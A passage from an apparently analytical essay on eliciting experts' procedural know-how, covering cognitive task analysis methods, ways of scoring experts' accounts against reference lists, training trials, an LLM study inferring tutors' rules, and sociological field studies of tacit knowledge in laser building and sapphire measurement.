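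Applied CTA gives a good account of what makes a job hard but not a complete list of its steps, because the interviewer limits the outline to six steps and then examines only those the expert calls demanding. If the expert no longer notices that a step is demanding, the two later interviews will probably miss it.

### Setting an expert a problem

Troubleshooting needs a different arrangement, because an expert who already knows what is wrong does not have to search for the fault. US Air Force researchers therefore had one expert set problems for another. They based their method, PARI (precursor, action, result, interpretation), on studies of over 200 aircraft-maintenance technicians. *A Procedural Guide to Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hall, Gott and Pokorny, 1995) describes the method in nine stages, four of which are preparation.

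The first expert invents a fault and writes down its symptoms. He then solves the problem himself, to anticipate what others might try. The second expert sees only the symptoms. At each step, she says what she would do (the action) and why (the precursor), and the first expert tells her what would happen (the result). She then says what she concludes (the interpretation) and sketches the equipment as she now understands it. They repeat this until she finds the fault.

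Two phlebotomists could do the same for a blood draw in which the flow stops. The second says she would change the tube, because the old one may have lost its vacuum. The first replies that the new tube stays empty too. The second then concludes that the needle has moved, and says what she would do about it.

The interviewer then goes back over the solution in five "rehashes":

1. Is the record of each step correct?
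2. What other results could have occurred at this step, and what would they have meant?
3. What other actions would have served the same purpose, and how do they compare with the one you chose?
4. What else could you have investigated at this point?
5. Which actions belong together, and why?

The second rehash turns a single path into a tree, since each alternative result starts a branch. The third and fourth bring out reasons based on effort and probability. One technician, for example, began with the parts that were easier to check and more likely to have failed. The researchers also gave the problems to intermediate and novice technicians, which is useful for learning where beginners go wrong.

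Hall and colleagues argue that PARI avoids the usual complaints about verbal reports because people speak while they solve the problem, but this is only partly convincing. PARI makes the expert give a reason for every action, and Ericsson and Simon expected that kind of talk to change performance. Three of the rehashes are also about things that did not happen. The result is better read as a set of branches the expert considers plausible than as a record of what she does at work. She also solves everything verbally, so the method does not capture her manual skill.

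The choice of experts may also bias the account. In a group of 25 to 30 technicians, generally only one or two met the researchers' criteria, which included being able to explain technical matters coherently. Selecting for this ability makes for better interviews, but the people selected may not be typical of those who are good at the job.

### Recording the task itself

In a concurrent think-aloud protocol, the expert first practises thinking aloud on an unrelated task, such as mental arithmetic, and then does the job while saying whatever passes through her mind. The interviewer says only "keep talking", and only when she falls silent. Afterwards, analysts split the transcript into short statements and label each one, for example as a goal, cue, action or check. Labelling requires judgement because different people put the same thought in different words.

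In a think-aloud exercise, experts describe the steps in the order they do them, and nobody has suggested to them what to say. But they will mention few of the steps that practice has merged, and some work makes talking difficult. A phlebotomist, for example, cannot easily think aloud about a difficult vein in front of the patient. In the review of health research, interviews were a source of data 73 times, observation 27 times and think-aloud exercises 10 times.

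In video-cued recall, the expert works undisturbed and then comments on a recording. Riggle, Wadman and colleagues (2013), in *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development*, combined this with PARI questions to study how doctors insert a central line, a catheter that runs into a large vein. One doctor performed the procedure on a mannequin while explaining it as if to a first-year trainee, then went through the steps again from memory to add any he had left out. Next, he watched the video with a researcher, who paused it at each step to ask what information had led him to act, what else could have happened and what else he could have done.

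The camera records steps that the expert does not mention, so the interviewer can ask about them. However, when she watches the recording, she may explain her own movements as an outsider would, by working out a sensible reason for what she sees. A ceiling camera also does not record what she feels with her fingertips.

Observation without a camera has similar strengths. Pfandler and colleagues had two trained observers watch ten operations, each lasting about half an hour, to compare what experts said with what happened. Observers gain some access to communal knowledge because they can see who hands what to whom and who warns whom, but they can't see when someone decides to leave something alone.

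Adding teach-back to observation tests the expert's account. The interviewer writes down the procedure as he understands it, then performs it while the expert watches. The expert should step in only if he asks for help or is about to do damage. If she coaches him throughout, they will succeed without learning what the account lacked. Each time he has to stop, he has found a gap. If he follows correct instructions and still misses the vein on a practice arm, the missing knowledge is probably somatic, and more interviewing will not supply it.

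Riggle and colleagues checked their list by having three more experts perform the procedure and comparing what they did with the list. This is a weaker test than using a beginner, because experts can fill a gap in a list without noticing it. The interviewer stops being a beginner after a few attempts, so somebody new should then take over. For a dangerous task, evaluators would have to confine teach-back to a safer surrogate task.

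### Recovering the order

Few procedures are a single sequence of steps, although people describe them that way. An interviewer who records every step as following the one before it will include some orderings that are only habits and miss others that matter.

Interviewers can find a true prerequisite by asking what must already be done before a step can begin, and whether it could wait until later. Cleaning the skin has to come before inserting the needle, but laying out the labels can happen at almost any point. Riggle and colleagues took the average position their experts gave each step, then enforced the cases in which one step could only follow another.

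Averaging a step's position across experts can mislead on its own. If one phlebotomist lists "check the patient's name" as step 1 and another lists it as step 9, when she labels the tubes, the average is step 5, where neither of them checks it. The best procedure may be to check the name at both points.

The interviewer finds branches by asking what else could have happened, as in the second PARI rehash. Loops are easier to miss, because an expert tends to describe a repeated action only once. In Annett's example of the smallest possible loop, a person checks whether a nail is flush with the wood, hammers it if it is not, and checks again. Riggle and colleagues observe that in many medical procedures, the usual response to an unacceptable result is to try the same action again. The interviewer therefore has to ask how many times the expert repeats an action and what they do after that.

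Every loop also needs a stopping sign, and experts often put these in words that a beginner cannot use, such as "until it looks right". The interviewer can ask for the last thing she saw, heard or felt before she stopped, and for an example of stopping too early. With these answers, the plan for part of a blood draw might read:

- Find a vein. If neither arm has a suitable one, stop and call a colleague.
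- Insert the needle. If no blood appears, adjust it slightly, once.
- If there is still no blood, take the needle out and start again at the other arm. After a second failure, stop and call a colleague.
- Fill each tube to its mark, and release the tourniquet before taking the needle out.

### Expert time and leading questions

Published figures for expert time are patchy and rarely include the hours experts spend reviewing drafts. The entries below without a named source are rough expectations, not measurements.

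| Method | Expert time | Where the interviewer can lead |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical task analysis | Depends on the depth; much can come from documents | Choosing the subgoals, which fixes what he asks about |
| Surgical CTA interview | Averages of 47 to 61 minutes per person for Pfandler and colleagues | Setting headings that the expert feels obliged to fill |
| Critical decision method | Often one to two hours per incident | Tidying the timeline and suggesting causes |
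| Applied CTA | About an hour for the knowledge audit as designed | Presupposing that the expert has each type of skill |
| PARI | Two experts at once, over several sessions; usually six to eight experts in all | Asking for a reason where there was none |
| Think-aloud | The length of the task, or somewhat more | Very little, if he only says "keep talking" |
| Video-cued recall | 2.5 hours for the one expert whom Riggle and colleagues filmed and interviewed | Choosing where to pause |
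| Observation with teach-back | One full performance to watch, and another for each attempt | Accepting help that he does not write down |

Interviews can take longer than planned. In *High performance coach cognition in the wild*, a study of sports coaches, knowledge audits averaged 118 minutes, about twice what the designers of applied CTA intended. Pfandler and colleagues' 13 interviews totaled nearly 12 hours. For the CTA stage of a surgical assessment, the EAES-SAGES framework suggests typically more than 15 experts and allows three to six months. Riggle and colleagues scheduled only four hours in total with four doctors, but they could not measure how long another 13 spent on a written survey.

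The interviewer's prepared materials can lead an expert as much as his manner can. One of Hoffman's follow-up questions is "Did you make a spatial picture in your head?", to which the easy answer is yes. For one question in his knowledge audit, the interviewer tells the expert that experts see patterns novices cannot, then asks her for an example of doing so. She may be reluctant to say she has none. Riggle and colleagues filled in their list of steps from published papers before they interviewed anyone, and later sent other doctors a survey based on it. The survey added no new steps. The list may have been complete, but the doctors may also have been reluctant to add to a long printed list, even though the form had blank sections for additions.

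Hoffman advises analysts to study the documents before the interview, because asking an expert what limestone is wastes her time. Hall and colleagues also found that an analyst who understands the problem gets a more accurate and complete record. But an interviewer who knows the manual will tend to interpret the expert's answers to fit it. As a partial solution, Hoffman suggests leaving the official operating procedures unread at first if the analyst wants to use them later as a check.

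Social norms can also make interviews less effective. Militello, Salwei and colleagues (2023) had to overcome such norms when they interviewed 102 anaesthesiologists after simulated emergencies for *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*. A doctor may, for example, be reluctant to ask another doctor something that sounds elementary.

An easy precaution is to ask the open question first and mark every item in the transcript as volunteered or prompted. Another would be to plant one deliberate mistake in the draft returned to the experts, and tell them about it afterwards. If most of them approve the mistake, their approval is weak evidence that the rest is correct.

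### Merging several accounts

Researchers who have several accounts usually combine them into a reference task list, which many call a gold standard, so that they can score any one account against it. Campbell and colleagues first sent each of the six surgeons a write-up of his or her own interview to correct. They then combined the corrected versions into one document, sent it to all six for another round of revision, and drew the checklist from the result. Doing the individual review first makes sense because a surgeon can more easily see what is missing from her own account before she has read everyone else's.

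To merge accounts, the analyst has to bring them to the same level of detail and decide which phrases mean the same thing. "Anchor the vein" and "pull the skin tight" are one step, and counting them as two would make it look as if each expert had left one out. The analyst then keeps every step that anyone named and records who named it. A majority vote would be a mistake at this stage, because a step that only one expert in six mentions may be either a personal quirk or something the other five no longer notice they do.

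When experts contradict one another, the analyst should find out why before choosing between them. One may have misspoken. They may use different routes that both work, in which case the list needs a branch. Or they may have different patients in mind, in which case the list needs a condition. Militello and Hutton's simulation interview rules out the last explanation by giving every expert the same scenario. Even so, the anaesthesiologists in the 2023 study interpreted and managed the same simulated case differently.

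A group meeting is a quick way to settle differences between experts, but a senior person may decide for the others, and people may leave out tricks they would admit to in private. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the downtown buildings she could see. He remarks that no official procedure would contain such a rule, and that many experts' methods depart from what they are supposed to do. A document circulated to a whole department for approval is likely to lose this kind of material.

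Researchers often use the finished list both to teach and to test. In Campbell and colleagues' study, 12 trainees who learned from the merged account averaged 17.75 out of 19 on the checklist, while 14 who had the usual teaching averaged 15.14. The difference probably overstates the gain in skill, because the checklist and the new lesson came from the same account and one of the interviewed surgeons taught the lesson.

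### Scoring one account

Coverage is the share of steps on the reference list that the expert's account includes, and the omission rate is the share it leaves out. Kendall's tau is commonly used to measure how closely the order of steps in the account matches the list, and it runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the exact reverse.

Suppose a bicycle mechanic explains how to replace a punctured inner tube, and the thorn that made the hole is still in the tyre. The last column gives an invented chance that a beginner will spoil the repair if nobody tells him about the step.

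| Reference list | Place in the mechanic's account | Chance of spoiling the repair if untold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take the wheel off | 1st | 0% |
| 2. Let out the remaining air | Not named | 0% |
| 3. Lever off one side of the tyre and pull out the tube | 2nd | 0% |
| 4. Feel inside the tyre for the thorn and remove it | Not named | 70% |
| 5. Put a little air in the new tube | Not named | 10% |
| 6. Fit the new tube inside the tyre | 3rd | 0% |
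| 7. Press the tyre back on by hand, without levers | 4th | 20% |
| 8. Pump up the tyre | 6th | 0% |
| 9. Put the wheel back on | 5th | 0% |
| 10. Screw on the valve cap | Not named | 0% |

The mechanic names six of the ten steps, so her coverage is 6/10 and her omission rate is 40%. Six steps form 15 pairs (6 × 5 ÷ 2). She puts 14 of the pairs in the same order as the list and one, pumping up the tyre and refitting the wheel, in the opposite order. Kendall's tau is therefore

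(14 − 1) / 15 ≈ 0.87.

A beginner who follows her account will probably leave the thorn in the tire, and the new tube will go flat, even though both figures look respectable.

Coverage does not reflect this because it counts every step equally. A second mechanic might name steps 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8. His coverage is also 6/10, but a beginner could manage with his account, because the steps he left out, such as putting the wheel back on, are ones that hardly anyone needs to be told. If an evaluator weights the steps by the last column, the first mechanic scores 20 out of 100 and the second 90. Such weights are hard to estimate, though they could come from watching beginners or from experts' ratings. *Identifying cognitive capabilities required for optimal surface extravehicular activity performance* collected ratings of this kind from spacewalk experts, who rated the mental demand of 32 subtasks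 from 0 to 100.

Equal weights are common. Campbell and colleagues' checklist gives three points for preparing the equipment and one for confirming that the tube is in the right place, so a trainee could skip that confirmation and still score 18 out of 19. Coverage also depends on how finely the analyst divides the steps. If he splits "take the wheel off" into three steps and the mechanic names all of them, her coverage rises to 8/12, or 67%, though she has told him nothing about the thorn.

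Kendall's tau does not penalise omissions, because the analyst calculates it only from the steps that the expert names. Someone who names just two steps, in the right order, scores a perfect 1. The measure also penalises the mechanic for a harmless difference, since people can pump up a tyre before or after refitting the wheel. If the reference list recorded only true prerequisites, that pair would not count, and she would agree with the list on all 14 remaining pairs. Even that would be weak evidence of expertise, because someone who had never repaired a puncture could work out most of the order from the fact that the tube goes inside the tyre.

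The reference list itself may be incomplete. If every mechanic the analyst interviewed checks for thorns without thinking about it, and none of them mentions it, the list will have nine steps instead of ten. The first mechanic's coverage then rises from 60% to 67% because her colleagues left out the same step she did. Another interview might not reveal the missing step, but a beginner trying to repair a wheel from the list soon would.

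## Controlled comparisons of what the methods recover

Surgical educators at the University of Southern California have published several studies that score experts' accounts against a reference task list. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three surgeons there teaching a cricothyrotomy (an emergency airway through the front of the neck), which Campbell and colleagues' trainees also learned. They then interviewed the same three surgeons using CTA and recruited three more to help build the reference list. The list has 46 entries: 27 actions, 5 decisions and 14 items of clinical knowledge.

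While teaching, the surgeons left out an average of 51% of the actions, 71% of the clinical knowledge, and 73% of the decisions. The figure for decisions comes from only 15 observations. Three surgeons could each have mentioned the same five decisions, and together they left out 11 of the 15.

The researchers also distinguished naming an action from explaining how to do it. The surgeons explained how to do only 13% of the actions. This is probably the more worrying figure for an evaluator, because a beginner told to "insert the needle" still doesn't know the angle.

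Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, had found much the same for colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. They filmed three colorectal surgeons, all recognised in their department as outstanding teachers, and asked them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible for junior residents watching. The averages for the two procedures are close, except on how to perform the actions.

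| Average share left out while teaching | Cricothyrotomy | Colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions not mentioned at all | 51% | 48% |
| Actions with no explanation of how to do them | 87% | 65% |
| Decisions not mentioned | 73% | 65% |

Individual colonoscopy surgeons explained how to do anywhere from about a quarter to half of the actions.

Some of these omissions are harmless. The colonoscopy checklist begins with obtaining the patient's consent and checking the equipment, which a surgeon has little reason to bring up once the examination is under way. Several of the decisions, such as which kind of wire loop to use on a growth, arise only with certain patients. Sullivan and colleagues filmed each surgeon once and acknowledge that a harder case might have prompted the surgeons to say more. The rates are therefore a better guide to what a good teacher says during one ordinary case than to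 what she is unable to say.

The interviews in the 2014 study come closer to measuring the second thing. Each surgeon first described the cricothyrotomy without prompts, covering an average of 44% of the list. The surgeons had covered about 40% while teaching, so the distraction of teaching explains little of the gap. The interviewer's questions recovered about 11 more steps, raising average coverage to 66%. An evaluator who could give only one of these surgeons a full CTA interview would still have missed about 15 steps on average (a third of the list).

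Some of the increase may have come from describing the procedure a second time, since people often remember more on a second attempt, whoever is asking. A control group that simply described the procedure twice would have shown how much of the increase came from repetition.

*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of getting surgeons to describe how to place an emergency shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury in the main artery of the thigh. Four trauma surgeons described the procedure from memory, five described it with visual aids and surgical instruments in front of them, and one had a cognitive task analysis (CTA) interview. The CTA account was about 70% more complete and accurate than the others. Surgeons who described the procedure unaided left out nearly 70% of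 the necessary decisions.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds because only one surgeon had the interview. Clark and colleagues chose that surgeon at random, but with only one person they cannot separate the effect of the interview from the effect of the surgeon. The finding about instruments is based on more people. Surgeons who had them to hand described the steps more fully, as the typing experiments would suggest. Putting the instruments on the table is also much cheaper than training an interviewer.

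### How many experts are enough

Chao and Salvendy (1994) measured how much interviewing more experts helps fill the gaps in one expert's account. According to later reviews of the experiment, the researchers recorded the actions of six expert programmers as they worked on difficult troubleshooting problems, and the programmers then explained what they had done. No single programmer could explain more than 41% of the actions in diagnosis, 53% in debugging or 29% in interpretation. Pooling all six accounts raised these figures to 87%, 88% and 62%.

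The pooled figures are encouraging for diagnosis and debugging, but the figure for interpretation is lower than one might expect from six people. If each programmer had explained 29% of the interpretations, and their omissions had been independent, the six together would have explained about 87% (1 − 0.71^6). So either most of them explained far less than 29%, or they tended to miss the same things. Shared omissions would fit Anderson's account of practice, since the most routine steps are likely to be the same for everyone who does the job.

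Sullivan and colleagues interviewed three surgeons because research in other fields suggested that two to five experts were enough, but noted that nobody knew the right number for surgery. The number probably depends on how similar the experts are, since three people who trained under the same teacher may add little to one another's accounts.

This is a serious difficulty for tasks with only a handful of specialists, who may well have trained in the same few places. An evaluator can at least estimate how many steps such a small group has missed. Suppose two sourdough bakers each name 30 steps, and 20 of the steps appear in both accounts, so that together they have named 40. The second baker named two-thirds of the first baker's steps, so if her gaps are unrelated to his, she probably named about two-thirds of all the steps. Her 30 steps would then imply a total of about 45, including about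 five that neither baker named. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate the number of fish in a lake from the share of marked fish they catch a second time.

If the bakers have the same blind spots, the estimate will be too low, so the analyst should treat five as a minimum. The calculation also works only if the analyst has kept the accounts separate, so it can't be done with accounts gathered in a group meeting.

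When two or three specialists are available, a recording of the task, or evidence from someone who learned it recently or works in a neighbouring field, is likely to be worth more than an interview with a colleague of the first specialist. The time required also limits the number of interviews. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise, and their own study took about 30 hours.

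### A list that comes from the interviews

The researchers drew up the lists for cricothyrotomy and colonoscopy from CTA interviews, then used them to show that CTA recovers what ordinary teaching leaves out. This scoring almost guarantees a good result for CTA, because the lists contain only what the interviews drew out. Any listed item missing from the teaching counts as an omission, but an item the interviews missed counts against neither method.

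Sullivan and colleagues found no established list of steps and decisions for colonoscopy, so they relied on surgeons at their own institution. They acknowledged that other experts might have given different results. One analyst did all the coding, so there was no way to check whether a second analyst would have divided the steps the same way.

The published coverage figure could be too low or too high. In the cricothyrotomy study, the average surgeon named about 31 of the 46 listed steps after prompting, which was reported as 66%. If learners don't need ten of the listed steps, and the surgeon skipped all ten, she named 31 of the 36 useful steps, or 86%. If learners need every listed step plus another ten that all six surgeons forgot, she named 31 of 56, or 55%.

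Omission rates from different studies are also hard to compare, because a list drawn from more experts will usually be longer, and each expert will appear to have left out more of it. To interpret a claim that experts omit "about 70%" of their decisions, an evaluator needs to know how many people the list came from and how finely the analyst divided it.

Chao and Salvendy avoided part of the problem by comparing explanations with recorded actions. This works well for programmers, whose actions leave a trace. It works less well for surgical decisions, particularly a decision to leave something alone. The other way to avoid the problem is to give the fuller account to learners and see whether they do better.

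### Whether fuller accounts make better learners

Campbell and colleagues' trial suggests that CTA interviews produce more than padding. Trainees performed a cricothyrotomy on a model, and those taught with a lesson based on CTA scored about 1.1 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average) higher on a 19-point checklist than those who had an ordinary lesson. The surgeons who marked the performances did not know which lesson each trainee had had.

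However, the checklist and the lesson shared a source, so the trial is still circular, but in how it tests learners rather than experts. The marks do not measure whether a patient would have got air sooner.

Campbell and colleagues also gave the trainees a written test of the actions and decisions. The CTA group averaged 18.17 and the others 16.71, a difference that was not statistically significant. The sample is too small to conclude that the CTA lesson improved what trainees could do but not what they could write down. With 26 people, a real benefit of half a standard deviation, about what the averages show, could easily fail to reach significance. There is also reason for some caution about the reported figures. The test before the lesson had a maximum of 17 points and the one afterwards was supposedly similar, yet the average of 18.17 and one group's spread of scores on the later test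 both imply marks above 17. The table of trainees' self-ratings compares groups of 10 and 21, although the trial had groups of 12 and 14.

A better test needs an outcome that does not depend on the list. Velmahos and colleagues (2004) measured one in a trial of new surgical interns learning to insert a central line. One group's lesson was based on a CTA, and the other group had the usual teaching. The CTA group scored higher on a checklist of steps, which is open to the same objection as before, but it also needed fewer attempts to get the needle into the vein. Attempts can be counted without the checklist, so this result answers the circularity objection most directly, though it comes from one small trial of one procedure.

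David Feldon and his colleagues used the method in undergraduate biology laboratory courses. Students whose instruction was based on a CTA wrote better discussions of their results than students who learned from an expert's own explanation, and fewer of them dropped the course. Both outcomes measure what students did, rather than how many steps the interviews recovered. But they concern reasoning and persistence, and a student can write a good discussion of an experiment without having the manual skill to carry it out.

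Another difficulty with these trials is that people who build a lesson from a CTA usually also organise it differently, for example as a procedure to follow where the ordinary lesson explains concepts. Learners might therefore benefit from the better design and not from the interviews. To address this, Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, analysed the content of the CTA and ordinary lessons in an experiment that was still under way. They concluded that the more specific information from the CTA accounted for significantly more of the variance than the choice between a procedural and a conceptual format.

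This supports the view that the content matters, but an analysis of existing lessons cannot settle the question. A cleaner trial would have one designer build two lessons of the same format and length, one from each set of content, without knowing which set was which. Campbell and colleagues matched their two instructors for experience and teaching ability, but only one had taken part in the interviews.

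Two meta-analyses suggest that the average benefit of CTA-based training is large. LearnLab's *Cognitive task analysis* quotes a 2007 review by Clark and others, which cites an early meta-analysis with an average effect of 1.72 standard deviations. Tofel-Grehl and Feldon (2013), who had more studies, found an average of 0.87. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.87 means that the typical person with CTA-based training did better than about 81% of the comparison group, and an effect of 1.72 means better than about 96%.

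The lower figure is more credible, but it may still be too high for an evaluator's purposes. Small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished, which inflates the average. Some trials also drew their outcome measures from the same source as the training, as Campbell and colleagues' trial did. A pooled effect also combines kinds of performance that an evaluator needs to separate, because gains in written answers, checklist marks and successful needle insertions can all appear as the same number of standard deviations. An evaluator cannot use it to work out how many more novices would finish a long procedure.

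Still, the trials count against the strongest version of the circularity objection, that CTA recovers only its own artefacts. If the analyst had merely padded a list of steps, the interns would not have found the vein in fewer attempts. But the trials don't show that any particular step matters, because a lesson with ten useless additions and one essential trick would also beat an ordinary lesson. To find out which additions matter, researchers would have to withhold individual steps from some learners. This is feasible for blood draws or bicycle repairs, but would take many more participants than these trials had.

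Learners' average gain also does not give an omission rate. If trainees who learn from a CTA do much better, the CTA contains something useful that the ordinary lesson lacked, but it may still omit something that would have helped them more.

### Inferring experts' rules from what they do

All of these methods depend on experts explaining themselves at some point. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to avoid this by giving a language model examples of what experts did and asking it to work out the experts' decision steps.

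The experts were maths tutors. Another research team had already collected 700 short text conversations in which a child in first to fifth grade makes a mistake. Each conversation comes with a novice tutor's original reply and a reply that an expert wrote later. That team had also carried out a CTA with four expert tutors, which produced a three-step framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy.

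Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations, with both replies, to GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and asked it to extract the thinking process of expert teachers. The version they later used with novices had eight steps, including acknowledging the student's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. They then compared this guidance with the CTA framework in two studies.

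In the first comparison, GPT-4o wrote replies to 122 new mistakes, with either the guidance from the conversations or the CTA framework in its instructions. GPT-4o also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Replies written with the guidance from the conversations scored 0.25 points higher on average.

The second study is more relevant to uplift because it had human participants. It analysed replies from 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths, who had studied one of the guides or none and then replied to five mistakes each. GPT-4o scored these replies too, but only for usefulness and caring. Novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts, and those with the CTA framework scored 0.43 below. Those with the guidance from the conversations scored about the same as the experts and 0.52 points above the CTA group, a statistically significant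 difference.

The result does not quite show what the paper's title claims. Most of the novices' advantage over the CTA group was in caring (0.82 points). The groups did not differ significantly in usefulness, which Cho and colleagues defined as helping the student find and correct the mistake. In the second of the eight steps, the tutor begins by acknowledging the student's effort, and about 60% of the replies from novices who had read this step opened with something like "Good try". Experts can surely put that advice into words. The four tutors' framework also includes encouragement, but only as one of many options.

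That framework was also easy to beat. Its users must choose from about ten strategies and a similar number of intentions, with no guidance on which suits which kind of mistake. It is closer to a scheme for classifying replies than to advice for a beginner. A fairer comparison would have had the tutors read the same 320 conversations and then write a guide for someone starting the next day.

Two other comparisons in the paper help to separate what the experts taught the model from what it already knew. In one, GPT-4o wrote guidance without seeing any conversations, and this guidance did about as well as the CTA framework in both studies. Similarly, in Nisbett and Wilson's job-applicant experiment, outsiders' guesses matched the participants' own explanations. If a model can write an equally good guide without seeing these tutors at work, either the interviews recovered little that was specific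 to the tutors, or the framework failed to preserve it.

In the other comparison, Cho and colleagues replaced the inferred steps with general tips from two college websites. The overall scores of GPT-4o's replies did not differ significantly, but the replies based on the inferred steps scored higher on usefulness, by 0.40 points over one set of tips and 0.60 over the other. This is the best evidence in the paper that the model had extracted something specific to teaching maths. When the model was given only one to three conversations, the replies were inconsistent and scored around or below the experts' level, but with many more they scored steadily above it.

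The scoring limits all of these results, and nobody measured whether a child learned anything. Eight people with maths tutoring experience rated 40 of the replies, and their ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). More fundamentally, GPT-4o's replies with no guidance scored about as high as the experts'. A novice who matches the experts' scores has therefore matched them on something the model could already do, and may still tutor less well than they do.

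The main findings held when a model from another company did the scoring, and when two newer Claude models from Anthropic carried out the whole process. They did not hold for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, whose inferred guidance worked no better than no guidance and worse than the CTA framework. How much can be recovered from a record of behaviour evidently depends on the model, so an evaluator could not assume that a result with one model will apply to the next.

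None of this applies to physical skill. A transcript contains a tutor's entire performance because her replies are text, but a video of a blood draw leaves out the pressure the phlebotomist feels under her fingertip. Even with a thousand such videos, a model would have to guess at that cue. Sensors might record the pressure, and a model might then infer a rule from it, such as how much the vein should give before she inserts the needle, but a learner would still have to practise until she could feel it.

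The approach looks more promising for weak tacit knowledge, especially where experts have recorded their decisions in writing but not the rules behind them. A harmless example is messages in which experienced bakers help beginners rescue a failed loaf. An interviewer could have a model draft a list of rules from the messages and ask the bakers to correct it. The model can invent a plausible rule as easily as a baker can, so the draft would need the same tests as any other account, starting with whether following it produces a better loaf.

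## Field studies of know-how in laboratories and weapons programmes

In a laboratory, researchers can check an expert's account without relying on anyone's list of steps, by seeing whether a person who follows the account gets the apparatus to work. Sociologists have used this check since the early 1970s, by studying scientists who were trying to repeat one another's work. Other researchers later asked the same questions about weapons programmes, where they could observe much less.

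### The laser builders

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. The device was small, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members in depth. He later interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

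He found the British laboratories by asking each one for the names of others. As a check, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, and found no laboratory he had missed. It was also easy to verify whether a laboratory had succeeded, because its laser either worked or did not.

None of the scientists interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one, and many had to go back for more help after a first failure. Scientists twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and failed both times.

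*Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, in Physics Today, includes his later example of what the papers left out. The lead from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, or its inductance (its tendency to resist changes in current) would stop the laser from working. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, while those who had only a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long.

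This is weak tacit knowledge, since someone can explain it in one sentence. But they have to know that the explanation is needed, and in 1971 the successful laboratories did not fully understand their own lasers. One scientist had four mutually contradictory theories of how his laser worked.

The experts also passed on a requirement that was false. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible, and Collins estimates that it could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. An evaluator who interviewed only the laboratory that supplied the equations would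 have recorded precision machining as a serious barrier.

Besides tacit knowledge, competition between the university laboratories was an obstacle. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. The scientists admitted this to Collins only after detailed technical questioning. One laboratory showed him equipment that it had kept from a rival, presumably because he was not a competitor. Early articles were also written mainly to establish who had been first, so failures to build the laser from them partly reflect deliberate omissions.

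Collins acknowledged that the case was not typical and probably suited his thesis unusually well. The technique was new, so nobody had learned the relevant skills as a student. Later articles were also much more detailed. One gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool, and an American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it when Collins wrote. The laboratory began by telephoning the article's authors to check the tolerances.

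### The sapphire measurements

Collins watched a later case as it unfolded. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) examines why Western physicists could not repeat a Russian measurement. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, indicates how slowly its vibrations die away. A group at Moscow State University had claimed for about 20 years to have measured Qs of up to 400 million in sapphire at room temperature. Until the summer of 1999, nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million. The result mattered to physicists choosing a material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors.

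To measure Q, the experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and times the decay. Any energy lost to the thread, the clamp or the remaining air lowers the reading, so a low reading could result from a problem with either the crystal or the experiment.

In the summer of 1998, members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov returned in 1999, and after another week's work they measured a Q of more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group soon repeated the result in California without him. Collins interviewed the Glasgow scientists that summer and watched them make a measurement, so his account depends less on distant memories than most field studies do.

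The Glasgow group changed several habits after watching Checkhov. The last column gives a rough judgement, based on Collins's descriptions, of whether a written note could have replaced the visit.

| Glasgow's earlier practice | What Checkhov did | Would a written note have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Pumped out the air for about two and a half hours before each run | Pumped for about half as long, saving the best vacuum for the final measurement | Yes |
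| Hung the crystal on a long thread | Used as short a thread as possible | Yes, though readers could mistake a published diagram of a short one for a simplified sketch |
| Used steel piano wire | Used fine silk thread for most runs | Yes |
| Greased the support with a laboratory grease | Used lard, or grease from his own skin | For the type of grease, but not the amount |
| Accepted a result after several matching runs in a morning | Kept making tiny changes for days | Partly |

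Most of this is weak tacit knowledge. The clearest exception is the amount of grease. Too much made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. One Glasgow scientist judged the amount by looking at the thin band of grease on the crystal, and described this as a feel gained from experience. Some members of the group found their own skin too dry to supply any grease.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from these techniques, because the visits also convinced the Glasgow group that the Russian result was real, so they kept trying when they might otherwise have given up. Collins considers this trust an important part of what the visits achieved. A group that believed the result might have found the silk thread for itself in another year, without being shown the techniques. An Australian group reported an independent replication in July 1999, using a tungsten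 wire.

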